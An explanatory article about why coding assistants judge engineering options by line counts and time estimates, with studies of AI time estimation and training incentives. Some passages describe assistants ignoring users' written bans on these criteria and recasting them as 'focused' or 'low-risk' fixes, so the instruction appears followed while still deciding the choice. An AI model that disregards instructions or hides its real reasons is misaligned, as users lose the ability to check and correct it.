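# Why coding assistants judge engineering options by lines of code and implementation time, and why telling them not to often fails

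## What are size and effort heuristics in coding assistants?

A coding assistant is a language model set up to write software or answer questions about it. One that reads files, edits them and runs commands by itself is called a coding agent. When asked to choose between two ways of doing a piece of engineering work, a coding assistant often estimates how many lines of code each would change or how long each would take, and often recommends the option with the lower estimate. The size heuristic is the habit of judging an option by how many lines or files it would change, and the effort heuristic is the habit of judging it by how long it would supposedly take to implement. Some users forbid both in written instructions, but assistants often keep using them.

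Suppose a company's program reads dates in twelve files, each with its own copy of the date-parsing code. Every copy has the same bug, which reads 03/04 as the fourth of March when the customers mean the third of April. The user asks a coding assistant what to do, and it offers two options. Option A is a 20-line patch to the one file where a customer noticed the problem, and the assistant labels it "quick". Option B is a shared date-parsing module for all twelve files, which changes 600 lines and which the assistant estimates will take "several days". The assistant recommends A, even though the user's standing instructions had already told it not to weigh lines of code or implementation time.

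Option A leaves the bug in eleven files, and the user had already ruled out both considerations the assistant offered in its favour. It might still be the right answer if the user had a demonstration in an hour.

Users describe much the same thing. On 6 April 2026, murkt (2026), a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, described battling Claude, Anthropic's model, over a "quick-n-easy wrong solution just because it's two lines of code". murkt wanted the best long-term solution. Users also complain about the time estimates. On 14 May 2026, after almost a year with Anthropic's coding agent, Stark (2026) wrote in *Quick Tip* that "Claude Code thinks 10 minutes is 8 hours". The report closest to the date-parsing case is *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* (2026), which found the agents "pretty lazy" about reading or modifying larger parts of a codebase. It warns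 that one can easily end up with 2,000 lines of Python, most of them repeating what other code already does.

These anecdotes come from people annoyed enough to write. Stark complains about a wrong number but doesn't say whether it affected any choice. The "just because" in murkt's comment is a user's interpretation of the model's motive. It may be correct, but murkt did not report asking the same question again with a different line count. *Agent behavior*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes the opposite problem, in which a team asks for one- or two-line fixes and gets over-built ones. In a later comment, murkt recalled that older Claude models used to pile abstraction on abstraction, and admitted to having been quite happy that same day with a "stupid and hacky" approach in a different project. So size can be a fair criterion, and Anthropic advises skipping the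 planning step if one sentence would describe the change. The concern here is with cases where size or time is the wrong criterion, or where the user has excluded it and the assistant uses it anyway.

### Reporting a figure, giving it as a reason, letting it decide

In the date-parsing example, the assistant reports figures such as 20 lines, 600 lines and several days. It may also cite them as a reason, saying it prefers A because A is quick, and it may actually base its recommendation on them. Users tend to describe all three behaviors as "it keeps going on about lines of code", but fixing one won't necessarily change the others.

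A consideration is a decision criterion if changing it alone would change which option the assistant recommends. Suppose the user tells the assistant that the shared module is also about 20 lines and just as quick to implement, with the bug and the twelve files unchanged. If the assistant then switches from A to B, size or time was a decision criterion. If it still recommends A, it mentioned the figures but chose A for another reason.

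Any of the three can occur without the others. An assistant could report that B changes about 600 lines but recommend it because the bug occurs in twelve places, in which case the size doesn't affect its choice. It could cite speed as a reason for a choice it would have made anyway, as people also do. Or it could choose an option for its size without mentioning size in the answer.

That last possibility makes an explicit prohibition, a written instruction not to mention or not to use something, unreliable. Suppose the user in the example adds the instruction "no line counts, no time estimates." The next answer contains neither, but it still recommends A, now as the "focused" and "low-risk" fix, and suggests the shared module for a later phase. The assistant may really have weighed risk, since a change to twelve files can break something in each of them, and a good engineer would mention that.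 Or "focused" may just be another word for 20 lines. Nobody can tell which from the answer, and the user is in one respect worse off than before, having lost a figure that hinted at the assistant's reasoning and could be disputed.

Some of the bans people write are of this kind. *No Time Estimates*, a rule file from a software project, contains the line "DO NOT MAKE TIME ESTIMATES", on the ground that estimates are consistently wrong and create unrealistic expectations. It has the agent use phases, milestones and complexity levels instead. This is sensible if the problem is that estimates mislead colleagues. In the date-parsing case, though, the agent would replace "several days" with something like "high complexity, three phases" and "quick" with "low complexity", and A would still look like less work. The advice in *Implementation timeline accuracy*, a thread on the forum of the software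 platform Replit, has the same limit. One user had noticed that Replit's agent now added implementation times to its plans, and another suggested adding a line to the project's instruction file telling the agent not to estimate time frames.

The instruction in the invented example goes further and forbids weighing the figures at all. Compliance is also much harder to check. Anyone can search an answer for the word "days", but they need at least one other answer for comparison to find out whether time decided it.

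### Where an instruction sits among the other influences

A written ban is one of several things that act on the model when it answers, and it is a late arrival.

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text turned into numbers. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a sequence, picks a likely one, appends it and repeats. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) gives the example of the unfinished JavaScript line "const x = await". A well-trained model gives a high probability to "fetch", which is common there, and almost none to "banana". The model computes these probabilities using its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training.

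Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, which for a coding assistant includes programs, documentation and discussions among programmers. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model's weights using feedback and rewards. People or other models may rate its answers, or an automatic check may reward code that passes its tests. The model then becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. Both stages leave the model with priors, which are what it tends to say or prefer before it takes the details of a case into account. A preference for small patches would be one such prior.

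A model's weights stay fixed after training, and Hallie, who works on Claude Code, says that nothing in a user's prompt or instruction file changes them. Such text can steer the model's predictions, often very well, but only for the request that contains it. A line such as "do not weigh implementation time" therefore cannot delete a preference that training put into the weights. It only adds an opposing influence, and which of the two is stronger may vary from one answer to the next.

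The model receives more than the user's message. A harness, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and context. According to Hallie, when the user presses enter, Claude Code combines the new message with the system prompt, the tool definitions, the instruction file, the conversation so far and any files in use, and sends everything as a single request. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes the user's new message as "only a small part of the context".

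The system prompt, which is the set of instructions a product's maker places before every conversation, can itself steer the assistant toward certain options. *Claude Code Prompt Patcher* (roman01la, 2026), a script published on 2 April 2026, rewrites parts of Claude Code's system prompt, and one of the sentences it replaces is "Try the simplest approach first". A user's standing instruction to choose the most durable solution may therefore conflict with a sentence in the same request that the user has never seen. By July 2026 Anthropic had removed over 80% of that system prompt for its more advanced models, so the April quotation may not describe later versions.

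The instruction file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, is a text file that holds standing instructions for a coding agent. It is the user's counterpart to the system prompt. Every Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. The model has no access to anything outside that window and its weights, so the harness reloads the file at the start of each session.

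Anthropic's documentation describes these instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", so loading one does not guarantee that Claude will follow it. The documentation warns that long files reduce adherence and recommends staying under 200 lines. If two instructions conflict, Claude may follow either. The documentation also advises users to write instructions concrete enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". "Do not print time estimates" meets that standard, but the user in the example cares about something harder to verify, which is that implementation time should not influence the recommendation.

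For things that must never happen, the same documentation points to hooks, small scripts that the harness runs at fixed moments and that can block an action whatever the model has decided. A hook could stop the assistant from editing a file, but it is much less useful for stopping the assistant from preferring one option to another, because a preference is not an action that passes through the harness.

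Coding agents may soon forget even a good instruction file. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* describes this happening with a specification in CLAUDE.md, which the author had expected the agents to remember. The author began repeating the relevant part in the chat, and guesses that the length of the task causes the forgetting.

### Implementation effort and the "effort level" setting

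"Effort" has two easily confused meanings in these products. Implementation effort is the work a change would take, which the assistant estimates when it writes "several days" beside option B. The effort level is a setting for how much work the model does on a request. According to Hallie, it controls how long Claude thinks, how many files it opens, how much it checks and how far it goes on a task before returning to the user. The harness sends the chosen level with the prompt, and the model has learned in training how to behave at each level. In Hallie's illustration, the same prompt yields roughly seven times as many tokens at a high level as at a low one.

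More work takes more time and money, so the default effort level is a compromise. Anthropic set it to high when it released its Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code in February 2026. The company changed the default after users reported that the model ran through their usage limits and sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen.

The setting can affect the date-parsing case indirectly. At a low level, the assistant might open only the file the customer complained about, never discover the eleven other copies, and recommend A for that reason. A higher level could well fix that. Hallie recommends raising the level when Claude skips a file or gives up partway through a refactor (a restructuring of existing code). In the example, though, the assistant knows about all twelve files, since it has described option B and estimated the work involved. More thinking might still lead it to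 B, but the setting doesn't specify which option to prefer.

A user who calls an agent lazy could be describing either problem. The comment by murkt about two lines of code comes from a discussion of Claude Code's February updates, in which murkt asked whether a system prompt change was to blame. The effort level, the system prompt and the model's own priors could each have produced the fix that murkt objected to, and we can't tell which did from the comment alone.

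## How accurate are the time estimates, and whose time do they describe?

In the date-parsing example, the assistant estimated that the shared module would take "several days". Users who let an agent go ahead with work like this often report that it finished far sooner than estimated. In August 2026, Eivind Kjosbakken wrote on Towards Data Science that Claude Code had estimated three to four weeks for a chatbot feature that took one day. Stark's complaint about ten minutes and eight hours is similar. We can't tell from such anecdotes how large the usual error is, or whose time the model was estimating. Three weeks might be a reasonable estimate for a human developer even if it is far too long for the agent.

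Researchers have measured the error by asking a model how long it will take to do a task, then timing it as it does the task. The larger models usually overestimate, but on average by much less than in the anecdotes.

### Tasks that take seconds

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) tested four models on 68 tasks, including coding, debugging, summarizing, reasoning and writing. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, which Garikaparthi ran on local hardware. Each answer took between 1 and 90 seconds.

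Each model estimated how many seconds a task would take and then did it, while Garikaparthi measured the actual time from the request to the end of the answer. The median ratio of estimated to actual time was 6.11 for GPT-5 and 3.60 for GPT-4o, so GPT-5 would typically predict a minute for a ten-second job. The small models underestimated, with median ratios of 0.55 for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 for Qwen3-8B. The paper's headline claim that language models overshoot by a factor of four to seven therefore holds only for the two OpenAI models. The OpenAI models' estimates tended to rise with the actual time, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.35 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). The small models' estimates showed no significant relation to the actual time.

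A model that misestimates how many seconds tasks take might still correctly identify the longer of two tasks. When Garikaparthi paired tasks at random, the models did this for nearly every pair, because one task often took two to four times as long as the other. So the assistant in the date-parsing example is probably right that changing twelve files takes longer than patching one.

Garikaparthi then tested the models on 26 harder pairs, and they scored between 46% and 58%, about what guessing would give. In 11 of these pairs, the task that looked harder was the faster one. For example, FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while a supposedly trivial task about swapping two variables took 20.3. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of the 11. Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judges duration by how difficult a task looks, since guessing would produce a score that low only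 about 3% of the time. But the other three models got five or six right, and if all four were guessing, the chance that at least one would score two or lower is about one in eight. In four of the pairs, the two tasks differed by less than a second. The result is suggestive, but many more pairs would be needed to confirm it.

The models' estimates were no more accurate right after they finished a task. GPT-4o's estimates averaged 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and GPT-5's averaged 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19.

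Garikaparthi also gave the two OpenAI models six jobs that required several steps and tools, such as building a web page or refactoring old code. GPT-5 finished each job in 41 to 75 seconds, after predicting that it would take 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o overestimated two very short runs by factors of 11 and 15, but its predictions for four runs of about ten minutes were off by a factor of 2.5 at most. When asked afterwards how long runs of that length had taken, it estimated 30 seconds.

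GPT-5's median overestimate also fell at higher effort, from 7.78 times at the minimal setting to 3.78 times at the high one. Garikaparthi attributes this to longer runs, which moved the actual time up toward the estimate. Telling GPT-5 about one of its misses seemed to help too. Its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times, but the tasks after the feedback were different, which may explain some of the improvement.

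These experiments have two serious limits as evidence about engineering advice. OpenAI has since released several generations of newer models, and most of the tasks took only seconds. A model that predicts 30 seconds for a 5-second answer is off by a factor of six, but a 25-second error wouldn't change any engineering decision.

### Tasks that take minutes or hours

*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a study posted online in August 2026, timed coding agents on longer work. It began with ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks. Each task gives the agent a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read, and the program's documentation. The agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way.

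The agent had to print an estimate in minutes as its first line of output and then start work. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in Codex, predicted 72 and took 17.5. Opus came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time on 64% of tasks, and GPT-5.5 on 1%. Both models predicted roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, and Opus was more accurate because it worked slowly enough for that to be about right. On the runs that Opus finished in under 25 minutes, it overestimated about as badly as GPT-5.5 did.

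An agent can guess too high, and it can also make nearly the same guess every time. To tell these faults apart, the researchers fitted a line to the logarithms of the estimates and the actual times:

log(estimate) = α + β × log(actual time)

They call β the compression exponent. An exponent of 0 means the estimates stay the same however long the task actually takes, and an exponent of 1 means they grow in proportion to the actual time. An exponent of 1 doesn't make the estimates accurate, since an agent that always doubled the true figure would also score 1. Opus 4.8 scored 0.24 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.19. At 0.19, a task that takes ten times as long gets an estimate only about one and a half times as long.

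Part of this flatness is unavoidable, because an agent's time on the same task varies from run to run in ways no forecaster could predict. Even ideal estimates would therefore give an exponent somewhat below 1, but this variation is unlikely to explain an exponent as low as 0.19.

The researchers next tested Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, this time asking for the estimate in a separate session so that it could not influence the work. In one version the agent saw only the task description, in another it also had the documentation, and in a third it could explore the program before answering. The extra information did not make the estimates more accurate, and it made Sol's longer.

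When an agent decides to stop also affects the result. Sol tended to stop after about thirty minutes almost regardless of the task, while Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes and passed more of the tests. To forecast its own time, an agent therefore has to predict how persistent it will be as well as how hard the task is.

ProgramBench covers only one kind of work, so the researchers also assembled AgentTime, a suite of 235 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. The tasks range from exam questions to software engineering and replicating research papers. Across 470 sessions, Anthropic's Fable 5 overestimated its time by a factor of 3, and Sol overestimated its own by a factor of 7. The error was largest on short tasks, and the estimates came close to the actual times only on tasks lasting roughly several hours.

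Even when the researchers counted only runs that scored 95% or more, Fable 5 overestimated by a factor of 3.1 and Sol by a factor of 9.9, so giving up early does not explain why the agents beat their estimates. The shared date-parsing module would be a short task by these standards, and the agents overestimated short tasks the most.

### Newer models

In October, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) continued the project with a revised suite of 222 tasks and three newer models, Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent forecast its time on a task in one session and did the task in another, with no time limit.

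| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median actual time | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Average ratio of forecast to actual time (geometric mean) | 1.3 | about 3 | 1.4 |
| Typical miss in either direction | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| Compression exponent | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.12 |

Fable 5.1 and Astra still overestimate on average, but only by 30 or 40 percent. Their individual forecasts remain poor, typically too high or too low by a factor of nearly three. The exponents are close to 1, so these agents no longer seem to give the same estimate for every task.

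This may not show progress, though. The suite mixes questions that take about a minute with jobs that take hours, so an agent could get a high exponent just by telling the short tasks from the long ones. ProgramBench's tasks are all of one kind, which makes it a harder test of whether an agent can predict how long a particular job will take.

Sol was also tested in both rounds, and its average overestimate fell from a factor of 7 to 3. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the tasks or the setup. One likely cause is that the August suite had more exam questions (78 of 235 tasks, compared with 52 of 222 in October), which are short, and short tasks produce the largest overestimates. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran every agent at maximum reasoning effort. If Garikaparthi's result for GPT-5 also holds for these agents, the overestimates would be larger at the lower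 settings that many people use.

### "You", an AI agent or a human professional

All of these figures come from asking a model how long a task will take "you". But the model gave the "several days" beside option B without being asked, and didn't specify who would do the work. A popular explanation is that the model gives the time a person would need, which it learned from people's writing about such work.

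*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* tested whether models give human time unchanged when estimating their own. In 4,100 fresh sessions, the researchers asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional", keeping the rest of the question the same. Fable 5 gave the human about four times as long as itself, and Sol about three times as long, so neither was giving human time unchanged. Replacing "complete" with "finish" moved the estimates by only about 10%, so differences in phrasing can't account for a gap that large. Both models also expected to be slightly faster than "a frontier AI agent".

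The models do allow for being faster than people, at least when the question specifies who will do the work, but not enough. On the AgentTime suite, Fable 5's estimates of its own time were on average three times too long, and its estimates for a human were four times longer than those. Multiplying the two averages gives a human estimate roughly twelve times as long as Fable 5 actually needed. The same rough calculation for Sol gives about twenty.

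The allowance also depends on the size of the task. Neither model predicted that it would be faster than a person on short tasks, but the predicted advantage grew to about tenfold on long ones. The most extreme case was rewriting LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua, for which Fable 5 predicted 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a human. Some of the human estimates may have been based on real projects, because the models' answers occasionally included the name of the person who first wrote the program. Both models predicted that a human would be faster at tasks that involve operating a desktop computer.

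None of these studies examined the time estimates that assistants give unprompted while comparing options. If "several days" means a human developer's time, its accuracy depends on how well models estimate human work, which they do moderately well.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates with the time developers had logged on 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects. Claude's ranking of the tasks by length had a correlation of 0.44 with the logged times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own advance estimates. On a measure that also reflects how far apart the times are, the gap was wider, with 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. Claude saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code. Claude's estimates were too long for short tasks and too short for long ones,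 and they tended to be too long overall.

METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, had GPT-5 read summarized records of Claude Code sessions and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same results. GPT-5's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of 34 estimates by METR's staff, and usually higher. Because the staff's figures were also estimates, the comparison doesn't show how close GPT-5 came to the true times.

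METR also found that, for one staff member, the number of lines committed each day accounted for about 46% of the variation in GPT-5's daily time estimates, even though METR had instructed the model not to go by the quantity of code alone. Larger changes may really take people longer, or the model may have relied on length anyway. In either case, the figure suggests that time estimates and line counts partly contain the same information.

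For the date-parsing module, then, "several days" might somewhat overestimate how long a human developer would take. The error is much worse if the agent will do the work.

### What a model cannot observe while it works

A model can't correct its estimates by noticing how fast it works. According to Garikaparthi, it has general knowledge of how long tasks take people, and the harness can tell it the current time, but it has no access to its own speed or to the time that passes while it generates an answer. The sequence of tokens it processes looks the same whether each token took a hundredth of a second or a tenth.

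A model's speed also depends on where it runs. In Garikaparthi's illustration, 200 tokens of code take 4 seconds on a data-center chip, 20 seconds on consumer hardware and 8 seconds over a network connection. Some providers offer one model at several speeds. The time also changes with new models. OpenAI reports that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using desktop software, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that had learned its own speed would have to relearn it after every such change.

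A coding agent can check the time by running a command. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* tested how much agents rely on this and other sources of timing information by asking them how long finished sessions had taken and removing the sources one at a time. With a tool that reported the elapsed time, the agents were right almost every time. Without it, they were still close if they had the original session, which contained file dates, log entries and the durations of earlier commands. Many agents searched their own records for such clues. When the researchers deleted the clues, the errors doubled.

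Ofengenden and Andriushchenko repeated the test on 23 tasks. Without time clues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, while Fable 5.1's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Much of the increase came from exam questions. On the other tasks, the errors were between factors of 1.4 and 2.0, so the agents could still infer something about how long they had taken from the record of what they had done. Simply counting events also gives information about duration. In an earlier test in Claude Code, the number of events in a session had a correlation of 0.91 with its duration, compared with 0.86 for the agents' own reports.

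An agent that doesn't check the clock can far exceed its time limit. In one run, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5.1 to work on a chemistry question for 75 seconds. It reasoned for 10 minutes before checking the time, remarked that it was pacing itself against the 1.25-minute window, and answered after 15 minutes.

Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, compared with 39% for Sol and 4% for Fable 5.1. It did this partly by waiting. In 14 of 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, it appeared to finish and then slept. Its forecasts of how long a task would take were still typically off by a factor of 2.9. A clock helps an agent that is already working, but an assistant recommending one option over another has to give its estimate before the work starts, when it has no record or elapsed time to check.

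### Why another study found underestimates

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, because it found that agents are too optimistic about the resources they will need. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* describes BAGEN's conclusions as opposite to its own.

Lin and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, fixing reported problems in real software, and a simulated warehouse. They first let each agent work without a budget limit and recorded what it used. Then they replayed the record and, at each step, asked the same model to give a range for what it still needed or to declare the task impossible.

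In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the predicted range fell below the true figure more often than above it. On the software repairs, even among successful runs, the range contained the true figure between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

However, Lin and colleagues mostly measured tokens. The warehouse budget included time, but only as weeks inside the simulation. An agent can underestimate its tokens and overestimate its minutes on the same job if it believes that it works more slowly than it does. Suppose it expects to need 10,000 tokens and 15 minutes, but needs 20,000 tokens. At 80 tokens per second, about the speed that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko report for Fable 5.1, those take just over four minutes, so the agent has predicted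 half the tokens it needed and more than three times the minutes.

*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* remarks that agents tend to underestimate how fast they generate text, as this explanation requires. Garikaparthi's tests of Qwen3-8B are also consistent with it. With its optional reasoning mode on, the model produced three to five times as many tokens, but its estimates did not increase to match. However, none of these studies ran the obvious check of asking one model to estimate both its tokens and its minutes for the same task.

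## How could training produce these habits?

Programmers judged work by its length, and often preferred the shorter job, long before language models existed. They regularly wrote about this in project plans, bug trackers and code reviews. Much of that writing is public, and a model pretrained on it could pick up both habits. Post-training could also produce them, because it rewards some code changes more than others. No published experiment appears to have traced either habit to particular training data, so the explanation rests partly on measurement and partly on conjecture.

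### Why programmers tied time to size

Software teams have to name a date and a budget before they start, and size is one of the few properties of a program that they can guess beforehand and count afterwards. In the late 1970s Barry Boehm, who directed software research at the aerospace company TRW, studied 63 projects there, ranging from 2,000 to 100,000 lines, and fitted a formula to them. Boehm published it in 1981 as the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO. The basic version for the simplest kind of project has a single input:

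effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

A person-month is one person's work for a month. Because the exponent is slightly above 1, doubling the number of lines multiplies the effort by about 2.07.

*SLOCCount User's Guide* (Wheeler, 2004) documents a free program that counts a project's lines of code and applies this formula to the total. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) put a version on the web and tried it on a project of 13,490 lines. Raising 13.49, the line count in thousands, to the power 1.05 gives about 15.36, and multiplying that by 2.4 gives 36.9 person-months. The tool shows this as 3.07 person-years, with an estimated cost of $415,101. Willison calls the cost estimates "of very little value". He spent about an hour of active time with Claude Code getting the web version to work.

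For the date-parsing example, the formula gives about 1.4 person-months for the 600-line module and less than a working day for the 20-line patch. Neither number is reliable, because both changes are far smaller than anything in Boehm's data. Because lines are the only input here, the time estimate adds no information to the line count. If the assistant's "several days" comes from the 600 lines, it has given the user the same reason twice. The formula also estimates only the effort a job takes, and a job that takes a lot of effort can still be the right choice.

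Many teams now avoid estimating in hours. They plan in sprints, which are short fixed periods of work, and give each item story points. *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models* (Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes these as unitless, project-specific estimates of effort that also reflect complexity and uncertainty. Team members agree on the points for each item and use them to forecast what they can finish in the next sprint. In the paper's examples, a link that failed to select the right item has 3 points and a new horizontal lane on a task board has 13. A team with room for 5 more points will fix the link and leave the new lane for later. Public project records contain many such deferrals as well as many estimates.

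Programmers also advise one another to keep changes small, for good reasons. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) cites earlier research showing that reviewers favour small, focused changes, that larger changes take longer to review, and that the size of a change predicts defects. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026), three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs. When a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair scored lower on a measure of excess editing about 95% of the time.

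Both repairs in each of those pairs fixed the same bug, so choosing the smaller one is sensible. Options A and B aren't equivalent in that way, because A leaves eleven files broken. A model that learned "smaller is better" without learning that both options must fix the same problem would give bad advice in cases like this.

### How next-word training could yield a number and a preference

The pretraining text might contain a sentence like "Rewriting the module would take two weeks, so I recommend patching it for now." When the model reaches "take", the actual next word is "two", so training adjusts the weights to make "two" slightly more probable after words like these, then does the same for "weeks". A single sentence has almost no effect, but after many similar ones the model will tend to continue "rewriting the module would take" with a period of days or weeks, and "this is a one-line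 fix that takes" with something like "a minute".

The procedure continues through the rest of the sentence. When it reaches "I recommend", the preceding words include a long estimate for the rewrite and the next word is "patching", so the adjustment makes the model slightly more likely to recommend patching after a long estimate. The model can learn both the number and the preference from the same sentence. It can also learn that people give effort as a reason after "I recommend".

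Nothing in this process checks whether the rewrite took two weeks. The sentence also leaves out a lot that its writer knew. Perhaps the team had a release on Friday, or a rewrite would have broken other companies' programs that depended on the old module. Perhaps the person who would have done the rewrite was the only one who could fix something more urgent. The advice may have been excellent for that team, but the reasons for it don't apply when a model repeats it to a user who has no deadline, no outside dependents and an agent to write the code.

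This account fits how pretraining works and would explain why the habits so closely resemble ordinary office talk, but it's still a conjecture about these particular habits. The companies that make the leading coding assistants don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't count how often a long estimate precedes a recommendation to patch. Nor can they compare that with how often programmers argue for doing the job properly, which is also common.

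### How well models know human effort

If models learned about effort from human text, they should be fairly good at estimating how much work a task takes a person, and within limits they are.

Shetty and colleagues gave four models the titles and descriptions of work items from 16 software projects and asked for story points. The models could give only short answers, which left little room to reason, so the test comes close to measuring their priors. On average, DeepSeek-V3.2's estimates correlated with the teams' own at 0.38, and Kimi K2's at 0.37. The better of two specialised systems trained on 80% of the data reached 0.33. The two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5 Nano, reached about 0.25, though they did better at ranking items by effort. These correlations are modest, and the models may have seen some of the answers in training because the items come from an older research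 dataset. Still, the result suggests that general training teaches a model something about which jobs programmers consider big.

Some of the remaining error came from differences in scale, because each team uses story points in its own way. Giving DeepSeek five examples from the same project, chosen to span the project's range of scores, raised its correlation to 0.45.

When Shetty and colleagues asked the models directly which of two items had more points, the models were right 56% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing the points that the same models had assigned to each item separately was more accurate, at 59% to 74%, although humans generally find direct comparison easier. So when an assistant weighs two options of similar size, even its claim that one is less work may be only slightly better than a guess.

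*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate times instead of points. The paper develops a way to infer how long a task takes people from which models succeed at it, and uses the two models' direct estimates as a baseline. Each prompt contained the full task description and some reference points for calibration. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, human annotators had sorted the tasks into four groups, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The models' estimates covered too narrow a range to separate the longer groups well. On Cybench, a set of computer-security puzzles, the models mostly ordered the tasks correctly but consistently overestimated their times.

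The Cybench result may make the models look worse than they are, because its human times come from competitions and record how long the first solver took, which is shorter than a typical expert's time. But the estimates of human time that Anthropic and METR checked also tended to be too high.

This counts slightly against the idea that models simply repeat the estimates they have read. Programmers usually underestimate, and projects overrun by about 30% on average, so copied estimates should be too short. Models may be combining estimates with other writing, such as accounts of how long projects actually took, or they may be allowing for difficulties that a brief description doesn't mention. None of these studies was designed to test these explanations.

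A model can know how long a task takes a person and still misjudge how long it will take itself. Models allow for being faster than people, but not by enough, perhaps because they start from the time a person would need and adjust it too little. Human text contains plenty of evidence of how long people take but, at least until recently, almost none of how much faster models are. A model can't correct the estimate from its own work either, because it has no clock.

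### What post-training rewards

If smaller changes earn higher rewards in post-training, the model will learn to make them, and it may also learn to recommend them. The leading companies publish little about the rewards they use, so most of the evidence comes from open models.

Models trained on software tasks are usually rewarded for passing tests. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that the open coding agent DeepSWE was trained with verified task completion as its only reward. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report for another open model, describes a similar set-up. The agent gets up to 200 turns to fix a problem, and then the project's tests are run to check whether the right ones have gone from failing to passing.

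Such a reward ignores design. Suppose the date-parsing bug were a training task and the tests covered only the file in which the customer noticed it. Options A and B would both pass and earn the same reward, but B touches eleven more files, so it takes more turns and is more likely to break a test that used to pass. Over many tasks like this, a model could learn that extra work adds risk and earns nothing. If the tests covered all twelve files, only B would earn the reward, and the model could learn that the extra work is worth doing. Which option training favors therefore depends on how much of the problem the tests cover, and nobody has published a measurement of that for the training tasks behind a commercial assistant.

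Some developers have used a reward more directly related to size. *SWE-RL* (2025) scored each patch between 0 and 1 by how closely its text matched a human developer's patch for the same problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also used similarity to a human patch, and found that comparing meaning worked better than comparing text.

A common way to score textual similarity is to double the length of the matching text and divide by the combined length of both patches. If the developer changed 15 lines and the model reproduces them exactly but adds 45 more, it scores 2 × 15 / (15 + 60) = 0.40. The extra lines reduce the reward by more than half, even if they are all improvements. A patch that is too small also scores poorly. If the developer had written the 600-line module and the model produced only 20 of those lines, it would score 2 × 20 / (600 + 20), or about 0.06. So the reward favours small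 patches only if the developers' patches are small.

The reference patches in the best-known benchmarks are small. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) puts the median patch in the original SWE-bench at about 15 lines in one file. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), Lu, Zeng and colleagues measured SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, and built new tasks from records of developers working with agents. *RealSWE* (2026) also draws on Verified and Pro, and *SWE-Serve* (2026) covers software for running AI models.

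| Tasks | Typical size of the reference change | Files changed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | median about 15 lines | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | median 25 lines | not given |
| RealSWE | mean 134 lines | 4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | median 173 lines | not given |
| Lu and colleagues' tasks from agent sessions | median 411 lines | not given |
| SWE-Serve | median 553 lines | 7 |
| *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* | median 1,465 lines | 15 |

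The 411-line figure is high partly because Lu and colleagues excluded changes of fewer than 100 lines. Even so, the newer benchmarks contain much larger tasks. If post-training on short patches did encourage the size heuristic, training on tasks like these might weaken it. But benchmarks are built to test models, so their patch sizes are only a rough guide to what companies train on.

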